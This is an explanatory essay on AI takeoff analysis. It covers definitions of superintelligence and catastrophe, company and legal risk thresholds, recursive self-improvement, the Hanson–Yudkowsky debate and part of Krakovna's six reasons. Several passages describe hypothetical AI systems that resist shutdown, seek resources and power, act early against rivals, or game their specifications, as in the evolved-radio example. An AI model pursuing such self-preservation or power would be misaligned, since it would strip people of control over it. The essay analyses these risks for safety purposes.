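# Which routes to dangerous AI a takeoff analysis must consider

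## What does a takeoff analysis try to answer?

In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A takeoff analysis tries to work out what would drive that transition, how long it would take, who would control the resulting systems and how much danger they would pose. It differs from a forecast of AI "timelines", which estimates when AI will reach human ability. People who agree that human-level AI will arrive in 2030 can still disagree about how takeoff would go.

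In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) suspects that most of the remaining dispute about AI risk is of this second kind. She writes that many people who worry little about catastrophe now expect human-level AI within a few years, but expect it to change the world very slowly after that.

### Where takeoff starts and ends

Human-level AI is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do remotely from a computer. Many authors use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for much the same thing, but their definitions differ in ways that matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also cites a large survey that asked AI researchers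 two similar-sounding questions. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an online catalogue of rival usages, quotes a more demanding standard from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the subject's vocabulary. He describes "strong superintelligence" as a level of intelligence vastly greater than that of all living people combined. Narrow AI, by contrast, performs well in only one or a few fields. An example is a chess program that beats every grandmaster but cannot write a letter.

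Neither end of the transition is sharply defined. AI systems acquire human skills at uneven rates, so one that has just matched people at its weakest skill will probably be well ahead of them at its strongest. The researcher Tobias Baumann objects to threshold definitions for this reason and proposes tracking the share of world economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems.

Other authors have also replaced the end points with something easier to observe. Cotra, who calls both AGI and superintelligence "very slippery" terms, asks how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would happen in each calendar year. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Tom Davidson, whose work Coefficient Giving published, measures from a point before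 human level, when AI could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks. So two people who both predict a "slow takeoff" may be predicting different things.

### Good's argument

The idea that AI might outpace its makers goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. His argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) has three steps.

1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
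2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

The second step follows from the definition and is hard to dispute. The argument depends mainly on the third. A machine that can design a better machine need not start a long chain of improvements, though Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that improvements can taper off if each is harder to find than the last, or if progress has to wait for something intelligence alone can't supply, such as computing power.

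Good's argument begins with a machine already far beyond any person, and this part of it does not explain how anyone would get to such a machine. Later authors begin with a less capable one. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as a chain of events in which *human-level* AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. That is a stronger claim than Good's, because a machine that only matches a person at designing AI joins a field that already has thousands of such designers. The argument therefore needs a further assumption about how many copies can run, how fast they work, or how much each improvement helps with the next.

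### Bostrom's three speeds

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or longer.

The speed of a takeoff determines how much chance people have to respond. Over decades, governments can pass laws and build institutions, and engineers can test each somewhat stronger system before building the next. Over months or years, they could do some of this, but in a hurry. If the transition takes a weekend, people have only the precautions they set up beforehand.

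Bostrom also defines a crossover, the point during takeoff after which the system's further improvement comes mostly from its own work rather than from the work of outsiders. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, he concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, because the effort going into the system would climb steeply after the crossover while further gains would probably not become much harder. The guide questions this conclusion, mainly because an AI project would have to grow until it contributed more to its own progress than the rest of the world did before it could reach the crossover, and few projects of any kind come close to that.

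The labels have changed meaning since 2014, so it is safer to compare takeoffs by how long they last. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. A six-month takeoff is therefore fast on their scale but moderate on Bostrom's. In Cotra's "slow" scenario, the world goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within years, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

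### Speed, continuity and distribution

People often conflate three questions about takeoff that need separate answers: how fast capability grows, whether it grows smoothly or in jumps, and how widely it spreads among AI projects.

AI progress can be smooth and still produce enormous change in a short time, although people often hear "smooth" as "slow". One common measure of AI capability is the length of task that a system can complete on its own, counted in the time a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), a progress report from the company that makes the Claude models, this length has lately doubled about every four months. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half in early 2025, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of twelve hours. That is three doublings in twelve months, as the trend implies, with no sudden jump.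 Another two years at the same pace would turn twelve hours into 768, or more than four months of full-time work, though the trend may not hold.

A jump, or discontinuity, is an advance much larger and quicker than the earlier trend implied. Katja Grace, who has studied the history of such jumps, measures them by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the usual rate of progress. If the move from an hour and a half to twelve hours had come in one week, with the trend otherwise unchanged, it would have been a discontinuity of about one year.

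A weakness of this measure is that it depends on which trend one draws. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the difference between fast and discontinuous progress, gives the example of world output over the last 10,000 years. The industrial revolution continues the trend if one fits a single accelerating curve to the whole period, but breaks from it if one extrapolates only from the centuries just before.

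The question of distribution was central to a long debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff, in which a single system quickly becomes too capable for the rest of the world to control. Hanson thought that no one project would pull so far ahead, but he still expected a fast transition. He argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in a matter of months. An analysis that takes "fast" to mean "one winner" would overlook his scenario, in which takeoff is both fast and widely distributed.

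The three questions affect one another. Suppose two companies are six months apart. If takeoff lasts thirty years, the company behind has nearly the same technology as the leader throughout. If it lasts three months, the leader may finish before its rival begins, and a lead that would normally matter little could, as Cotra suggests, become a lead of centuries in weapons technology. A fast takeoff can therefore concentrate power, but this also depends on how far apart the projects start and how easily they can copy one another.

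### Recursive self-improvement and two terms close to it

Good's third step is now usually called recursive self-improvement, a term that Yudkowsky popularised. It generally means that AI helps build more capable AI, which then helps build the next generation. Authors disagree about how much of the work the AI must do for the term to apply.

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement strictly, as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and adds that "we are not there yet". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term more broadly, for everything from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where they do none, including loops whose gains soon fizzle out.

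Recursive self-improvement is already happening in the broad sense of the term. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Recursive self-improvement in the strict sense has not begun, so a headline that doesn't specify the sense is close to useless.

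In either sense, the loop can run through a whole research organisation, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses, including its AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres. It doesn't require a lone program that rewrites its own code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds two ways to improve besides better code. AI systems can generate better data for training their successors, and groups of them can become more capable by dividing up the work and specialising.

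The term "recursive self-improvement" describes who or what does the improving. Writers often treat two other terms as synonyms for it, but those terms describe how the pace of improvement changes.

Self-sustaining acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, is AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. An intelligence explosion, as Chan and colleagues use the phrase, is feedback from AI to AI research strong enough to compress years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for a more extreme case, a curve on which capability reaches infinity in finite time. Such curves are useful in mathematical models, but Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to follow one all the way.

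A few imaginary cases show how the three come apart:

- AI tools let a laboratory finish a year's research in six months, and then help no further. This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but the pace has risen once and stayed there, so the acceleration is not self-sustaining.
- Each improvement raises the pace of the next by a little, with the same staff and the same computers. Now the acceleration is self-sustaining, but if the pace rises by only a few per cent a year, decades will pass before anything resembles an explosion.
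- A company automates its AI research completely, and finds that each new idea is so much harder to come by than the last that progress slows down. This is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, with neither of the other two.
- Years of progress arrive within months, but only because the company keeps adding vast numbers of new computers for its AI researchers to use. This is an intelligence explosion that would stall if the deliveries stopped.

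The third case is the one people most often rule out without argument. Full automation of AI research would be momentous, but it would not by itself determine how fast later developments come.

### The danger may come before the end

A takeoff analysis can estimate how long people would have between the arrival of human-level AI and the arrival of superintelligence. Treating that period as the time available to avert a catastrophe assumes that nothing short of superintelligence can cause one.

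An analysis confined to the usual takeoff period could miss some dangerous AI. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as cyberattack or mathematics long before it does so generally. They offer this as reassurance because society would have more time to respond before general superintelligence. But superhuman skill at cyberattack is itself dangerous, and it could arrive before the takeoff period begins. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes a related point about smooth growth. If very powerful AI comes after merely powerful AI, serious problems, perhaps even threats to human survival, could appear before the period in which people expect a fast takeoff. The takeoff period may also never end, because AI could level off somewhere near human ability. The analysis would then show no takeoff, whatever those systems had done.

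What makes a system dangerous is therefore a separate question from how quickly it becomes superintelligent. A route is a causal path by which an AI system, or a set of them, comes to be able to cause a catastrophe, and there are at least five to consider:

1. AI helps to build better AI, and the feedback becomes an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence.
2. AI comes to far exceed people without improving itself, because human researchers find better methods or use more computing power, either through steady progress or in a sudden jump.
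3. AI systems individually no more capable than people overpower them through sheer numbers, speed and coordination.
4. AI with only a few dangerous skills, such as cyberattack or the design of biological weapons, causes a catastrophe through its own actions or in the hands of people who misuse it.
5. People hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they can no longer take control back, although no system ever seizes it.

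## Which AI systems count as dangerous?

Each of the five routes ends with AI that can cause a catastrophe, so a takeoff analysis has to define "catastrophe" and identify which systems could cause one. Some authors include only AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, while others base their definitions on the size of the harm or on properties such as the ability to plan. AI companies and legislators have written their own definitions because they have to decide which models need safeguards.

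### World domination

The best-known picture of a dangerous AI comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A system becomes superintelligent and so gains a decisive strategic advantage, his term for technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. This case is worth worrying about because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. It also simplifies the analysis, because if an AI far exceeds the best people in nearly every field, nobody needs to work out which skill it would use against them.

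A definition of dangerous AI that requires a decisive strategic advantage is too narrow. It would exclude an AI that destroyed human civilisation and itself in the same attack, because that AI would never dominate the world. It would also exclude an AI that killed a hundred million people before someone shut it down.

Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, also doubts that a hostile AI would always wait until it could win outright. Suppose two AI systems could each take over the world given enough time to prepare. Each risks the other moving first, so each has a reason to act early even with a poor chance of success, and a failed attempt could still kill a great many people.

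### Ten million deaths

Sotala therefore uses a lower bar, a major strategic advantage, which means enough superiority to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He counts a risk as catastrophic if it could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and kill ten million people or more. The figure is a convention, since a disaster that killed nine million would be about as important to prevent. Sotala adds that such a catastrophe could lead to a worse one by disrupting the institutions that people need to deal with the next out-of-control AI.

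Under the lower threshold, AI that is far from superintelligent can count as dangerous. Superintelligence matters to Bostrom's argument because it would include whatever skills a takeover needs. An AI with only those skills would be just as worrying. Sotala calls them crucial capabilities and focuses on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, though he expects that others exist.

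The idea also answers a common objection to worrying about superintelligence, that intelligence has many dimensions and no machine will lead on all of them. A dangerous AI only has to be good enough on the dimensions that matter. In some positions, it would not even have to be better than people. Sotala points out that someone with ordinary human intelligence could start a world war if they controlled a nuclear power's arsenal.

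### Planning, awareness and unstoppable change

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) defines his class of dangerous systems as those that are all three of "advanced, planning, strategically aware", which he calls APS systems.

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
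- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is good enough to represent what it would gain from power over people, for instance by acquiring more computing power or preventing a shutdown.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, meets the planning condition but lacks strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't meet the planning condition unless it chooses its words to advance some objective.

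Carlsmith requires planning and awareness because he is interested in AI that works against attempts to stop it. Radioactive contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist being cleaned up. If an AI never sought power, he finds it much harder to see how people would fail to notice and contain it before the damage threatened humanity's whole future. The catastrophe he has in mind is the permanent disempowerment of practically everyone.

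This argument is weaker for smaller catastrophes, which could be over before anyone contained them. It also leaves out what a human user can contribute. A terrorist group with a powerful biology model would supply the objectives and plans, and would certainly try to evade the authorities, so the model wouldn't need to do any of this itself.

A perfect threshold would include every dangerous system and no others. Carlsmith has never heard of a good threshold of this kind and doubts that one exists. He prefers to include too much, and accepts that some APS systems may turn out not to be threatening.

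Critch and Krueger (2020) focus on a different property in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They call an AI system "prepotent" if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone agreed to try. Their "system" can be a collection of programs with different owners, and the programs need not cooperate.

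Critch and Krueger deliberately avoid the concept of superintelligence, since an AI wouldn't need every skill it implies. They suggest several abilities that might each be enough:

- to do science and engineering better than all the world's top experts together
- to copy itself and use up physical resources faster than people can respond
- to persuade nations to give up control of their resources

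One analogy for rapid copying is a virus, which can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than the animal. It only has to get past the immune system.

Prepotent AI could in principle be good for people. Critch and Krueger use "misaligned prepotent AI" only for a system that would make the Earth unsurvivable for humans. They think prepotent AI is likely to do this unless people take great care, because human bodies, unlike machines, need a narrow range of temperatures, air, water and food.

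The condition about everyone agreeing is awkward because it excludes harmful AI systems that humanity could stop but doesn't. If all governments and companies could stop a system by acting together, but some of them profit from it and refuse, the system isn't prepotent even though the harm continues. Critch and Krueger mention but don't pursue a related case, in which people could prevent their own extinction at every step but never do.

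### Company thresholds

AI companies define dangerous capabilities for a more practical reason, which is to decide when a model needs stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the principle behind its original policy as if-then commitments, which require the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. Such a threshold should be reached before the danger arises. A model that crosses it could be dangerous without safeguards, but this does not necessarily mean that a catastrophe is near.

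OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of such harm. A "Critical" capability creates a meaningful new risk with no ready precedent. OpenAI applies the two levels in three fields.

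| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the laboratory work for a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cyberattack | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or the search for useful flaws and ways to exploit them | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or invents and executes new attacks from a broad goal |
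| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by an agent better than human research scientists or by a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months running |

A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. If a model is Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified what those safeguards should be. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework.

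Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. This is much like the division between High and Critical in OpenAI's biology category. Anthropic has changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) several times this year, most recently with version 3.4, in force since July.

One of those changes altered the wording of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks company documents, the older text was about help for expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Under the newer text, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model might give such teams a great deal of help before it could replace those specialists.

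Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In November 2026 the company said it had met this threshold, basing the claim on models it expects to build. The threshold is much lower than OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, which requires progress to be five times as fast. Neither company has to show that faster research would kill anyone. The worry is that new dangers would arrive faster than people could find and control them.

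### Legal definitions

Lawmakers have set a lower threshold for harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. These figures follow California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, whose definition of catastrophic risk also counts serious injuries.

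The European Union's AI Act sets no death toll for what it calls systemic risk. The term covers large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, including harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. OpenAI sorts the risks it must assess into four categories:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections
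- loss of control, which includes acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them

The word "catastrophic" therefore covers a very wide range of harm. Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths is 200,000 times California's fifty, and Carlsmith is concerned with the fate of nearly everyone alive. Two analysts who agree completely about a model's abilities could still disagree about whether it poses a catastrophic risk.

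### Why an ability score can't settle the matter

Agreeing on the size of the harm would not settle which systems count as dangerous either, because the same AI can be dangerous in one setting and fairly safe in another. A model that can design a deadly new virus is one example.

How much harm an AI system could do by designing a pathogen depends first on the world's defences. If laboratories can produce a vaccine within weeks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA check every order, the design is much less useful to an attacker. Sotala says of biological warfare generally that the level of skill that poses a major risk depends on how good the defences are. A change in defences can therefore change whether the same system counts as dangerous.

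How dangerous a model is also depends on its access to tools and equipment. A model that can only produce text needs somebody to do the laboratory work, while one connected to automated equipment might do it alone. Skill at cyberattack likewise does little damage without the right tools and access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced the first model the company placed at its Critical level for cyberattack, describes what the model can do "with the right tools and access".

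The number of copies of an AI can matter as much as the skill of each copy. A million copies of an AI that works as well as a competent engineer would form a larger workforce than most companies have. A test of one copy would give the same score whether or not the others existed.

Finally, the danger depends on who directs the system. Vaccine researchers and terrorists might ask the virus model nearly the same questions. The model's help also matters more to some users than to others. An expert may already know most of what the model could explain, which is why OpenAI's High level in biology refers to novices.

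Companies must also choose a baseline. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from the tools of 2021. If it instead compared each model only with the previous one, a long series of small improvements might never count as significant, even though together they put a weapon within reach of many more people.

A single score is still attractive because everyone can compute it in the same way. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes industry-wide thresholds based partly on perplexity, which the company calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing evenly among ten options.

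Such a score could work as an alarm that prompts closer inspection. It can't identify dangerous systems by itself, because a model in a sealed computer has the same perplexity as a copy with a bank account and a laboratory. OpenAI proposes using the score alongside other evaluations. Under its proposal, permission to go beyond the first threshold would depend mainly on how well people can monitor a model.

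### Four systems compared

The definitions come apart most clearly on particular cases. Consider four imaginary systems, with no special safeguards on any of them:

- A superintelligence has its own goals and is in a position to take over the world.
- A million copies of a human-level AI plan and work together. Each is about as able as a good professional and understands its own situation.
- A small, specialised biology model has no goals. It can give an expert the design of a new virus capable of killing tens of millions.
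- A cyber agent can break into well-protected power grids and hospitals without guidance. It plans its attacks with great skill, but its model of the world covers only computer networks.

| Definition | Superintelligence | Million copies | Biology model | Cyber agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage | Yes | Only if superintelligent as a group | No | No |
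| Sotala's major strategic advantage | Yes | Yes, if they could kill ten million | Yes, through its user | Yes, if it could kill ten million |
| Carlsmith's APS system | Yes | Yes, as a group | No | No |
| Critch and Krueger's prepotent AI | Yes | Only if humanity could not stop them | Probably not | Probably not |
| OpenAI's Critical level | Yes | Yes, if they make AI research five times as fast | Yes | Yes |
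| Californian and EU law | Yes | Yes | No, too specialised | Yes, if built on a large general-purpose model |

Several of these entries are open to argument. No single copy in the second column outperforms the best people, but Carlsmith allows one system to consist of many smaller ones, and a million cooperating professionals would outperform any individual at many tasks. The cyber agent falls outside Carlsmith's class of APS systems only because it knows nothing about people or power. It would qualify if it learned about them, even if it got no better at hacking.

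Both laws in the legal row apply to large, general-purpose models, which they identify partly by the computing power used in training. This spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but it leaves out specialised models that could do more harm than many of the large ones.

### Too narrow and too wide

An analyst who counts only superintelligent AI as dangerous will mostly study how AI becomes superintelligent. They would exclude human-level systems in large numbers, AI with a few dangerous skills and the gradual loss of human control without looking at the evidence on them. The conclusion that catastrophe requires superintelligence would then follow from the choice of definition.

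Longer lists of dangers can also leave out a route. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if tests can measure it and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A gradual handover of decisions fits these conditions badly, because the harm builds up over years and no test of a single model would reveal it. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also handles persuasion outside the framework. Yet Sotala counts social manipulation among the crucial capabilities, and Critch and Krueger list persuading nations to surrender their resources as one way for an AI to become prepotent.

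A broader definition also has drawbacks. Faulty flight-control software contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. If dangerous AI included every program that could contribute to fifty deaths, it would include that software, and studying it would reveal nothing about takeoff. California avoids this by limiting its definition to very large AI models and particular kinds of misconduct.

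A wide class also makes probabilities harder to interpret. The more weak systems it contains, the smaller the chance that any given member causes a catastrophe. Carlsmith warns readers to account for this when they estimate the risk, because he included some systems that may not pose much of a threat even in large numbers.

A takeoff analysis can reasonably count as dangerous any AI system or group of systems that could cause a catastrophe on Sotala's scale, given the tools, users and defences it is likely to meet. Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths excludes faulty aircraft software but includes a pandemic from which most of humanity recovers. All four systems in the table could qualify. People could also permanently lose control of their future without anybody dying, so the analysis should count that loss as a catastrophe too, as Carlsmith does.

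## Does the case for danger depend on recursive self-improvement?

Some people dismiss the danger of AI because they find an intelligence explosion far-fetched. Their argument also assumes that only an explosion could lead to a catastrophe. This assumption is easy to overlook because so much writing about dangerous AI starts from Good's self-improving machine.

### Sufficient, necessary or contributing

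Recursive self-improvement could be related to catastrophe in three ways:

- It could be sufficient, so that any AI that improves itself recursively becomes able to cause a catastrophe.
- It could be necessary, so that no AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe without it.
- It could be a contributing cause, which makes a catastrophe likelier or brings it closer, although one could happen anyway.

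It is hard to defend the claim that recursive self-improvement is sufficient for danger on the broad definition, which counts any help that AI gives to AI research. Such help could level off long before any system became dangerous. The claim is more plausible on the strict definition, but even a fully automated laboratory could run into diminishing returns. And even if an AI became able to cause a catastrophe, there would be one only if the AI caused it or somebody used the AI to do so.

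Whether dangerous AI requires recursive self-improvement depends on how the term is defined. In the strict sense, it means that an AI designs and builds its successor on its own. Suppose human researchers build a model that can design a pandemic virus, and a terrorist group gets hold of it. The model would be dangerous even though no AI had designed its own successor. If this scenario is possible, strict self-improvement isn't necessary for danger.

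Even under the broad definition, recursive self-improvement can be involved in a catastrophe without being necessary for it. AI already contributes to AI research, so any AI catastrophe from now on will probably involve a system that earlier AI helped to build. Almost every recent war has likewise involved mobile phones, though wars don't need them. To find out whether the AI's help mattered, an analyst has to imagine the same research without it. If people would have built the same system two years later, self-improvement made the danger arrive sooner but did not create it.

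Two years could still matter a great deal, because governments and safety researchers might have used them. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib also points out that a self-improving AI could grow more dangerous without people realising until it was too late. So there are good reasons to consider self-improvement a contributing cause, even if it is neither sufficient nor necessary.

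### The plan to build a seed AI

People came to link an intelligence explosion with catastrophe partly because some of the people who first worried about dangerous AI hoped to set off an explosion themselves. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set out a route from the technology of the time to an intelligence greater than any human's. People would write the first version of a "seed AI", a program that could "understand and rewrite its own source code", as he put it in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*. The program would then improve itself until it could decide what to do next. Yudkowsky (2000) announced the plan on New Year's Day with a target date of 2010, assuming work began soon.

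In a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that 80 per cent of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10 per cent into its ability to improve itself, and 10 per cent into "Friendliness", his term for benefiting people and not harming them. His employer, the Singularity Institute, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treats a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent, potentially with nearly absolute physical power over the world, as the default scenario. Yudkowsky planned around a rapid takeoff because he thought it the most likely outcome and because he wanted a margin of safety. A cautious investor in a toll bridge assumes that few drivers will use it, while a cautious engineer assumes heavy traffic and fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a designer of friendly AI should prepare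 for a takeoff lasting weeks or hours, even if a cautious forecaster would expect months or years.

The second reason doesn't support the idea that slower AI is safe. An engineer who designs a bridge for heavy trucks isn't claiming that a badly built one would hold up under cars. But the intelligence explosion soon became part of how the institute described the danger. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe resulting from such an explosion. A reader who thought the explosion impossible could reasonably have concluded that the institute had no remaining cause for concern.

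### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued online about whether generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "go foom". MIRI collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but by his count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

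Hanson's real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. That was as good a start as UberTool could have had, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

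Yudkowsky replied that competitors differ in what he called recursivity, or how quickly their output becomes an input to further production. He thought that this, and the way earlier gains make later ones easier, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. A mouse makes a programmer a little more productive but doesn't change the programmer's brain, whereas an AI that improves its own thinking can use the improved thinking to make further improvements.

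Hanson also thought the gap between competitors mattered for safety. He suggested that people who feared a single dominant winner should welcome whatever keeps competitors close, such as information leaks and shared technical standards. Yudkowsky objected that an AI could be far more powerful than anyone else and still treat people well.

An AI can be dangerous without being dominant. If Hanson was right, the rest of the world would keep up with any one project. That would be a good defence against a lone AI that tried to take over, but a poor one against a terrorist with a biology model. The leaks that help a rival laboratory catch up could also help the terrorist.

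### What was the argument for?

By 2022, critics were asking why MIRI had spent so long on recursive self-improvement. Two of its staff, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, reply in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* that the critics have forgotten what people believed around 2008. Most people then either ignored advanced AI or assumed that it could never far exceed human ability. Others thought it would far exceed human ability without disturbing the usual pace of growth. The argument about recursive self-improvement was meant to answer these views. Its important conclusion was that sufficiently capable AI would rapidly leave people far behind, and a seed AI was only one way for that to happen.

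A reader's review beneath the post by Soares and Bensinger calls this account misleading, because the Singularity Institute intended to build a seed AI. Yudkowsky's early plans support the reviewer. They contain a target date, a division of labour and, in *Milestones for GISAI* (2001), the first tests that the program would have to pass, details that a mere debating point would not need. However, an argument can be both a plan and a rebuttal, and Soares, who joined the field in 2013 or 2014, accepts that a seed AI was one of Yudkowsky's top guesses before deep learning took off.

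Developers build today's leading AI systems with deep learning, which means training a very large network on data rather than writing out how it should think. The result is too complicated for them to understand in detail, and the system may not be able to understand itself either. A seed AI would have been easier to rewrite because it would have been small and tidy.

Soares and Bensinger's main concession in the post is that they no longer assume an AI must improve itself before it can cause a catastrophe. If the first general AI is a complicated mess, they write, it might work out how to kill everyone with nanotechnology before it works out how to improve itself. They still consider it plausible that early general AI could get a big boost by working on its own design, and they expect self-improving systems to be even harder to understand and control.

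More generally, AI may not need to improve itself before it becomes dangerous. AI research is one job among many, and nothing about it suggests that AI will master it long before all the others. If AI improves at most kinds of work at roughly similar rates, it will surpass people at many of them, perhaps including some dangerous ones, before it surpasses them at AI research.

AI's progress in programming weakens this argument somewhat. Programming is a large part of AI research, and AI now writes most of the code at some AI companies. But research also involves choosing what to try and judging whether it worked, so we can't tell from AI's skill at writing code which kind of work it will master first. And recursive self-improvement isn't necessary for danger if even one dangerous skill could arrive before it takes off.

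### Krakovna's six reasons

The most direct argument that the danger does not depend on recursive self-improvement is Krakovna's *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015). She thought an explosion relatively likely, but she would have expected general AI to threaten human survival even if she had known that an explosion was impossible. She gave six reasons, which serve rather different purposes.

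Companies, governments and researchers all gain from building the most powerful AI they can, as quickly as they can. Human intelligence is unlikely to be the upper limit, since machines can have more memory, speed and computing power than a brain. People could therefore keep improving AI past their own level without its help. The case for danger without an intelligence explosion depends heavily on this possibility, because human research must produce the greater ability instead. It assumes that human researchers can keep finding and paying for improvements, which incentives alone can't guarantee.

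Her second reason is that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off and if it has more computers. An AI that pursues these things could come into conflict with people without hating them, much as people destroy animal habitats to get natural resources. The argument applies only to systems that plan in pursuit of goals, but a system can do this without having improved itself. However, a motive to gather resources is harmless in a system that lacks the means to do so.

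The third reason is that machines often do what people asked for instead of what they wanted. Krakovna's example is an experiment in which a program that imitated evolution was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up a suitable signal from nearby computers, so surprises of this kind don't require an advanced system. This mistake was harmless, and it would be catastrophic only in a system with far more power over the world.

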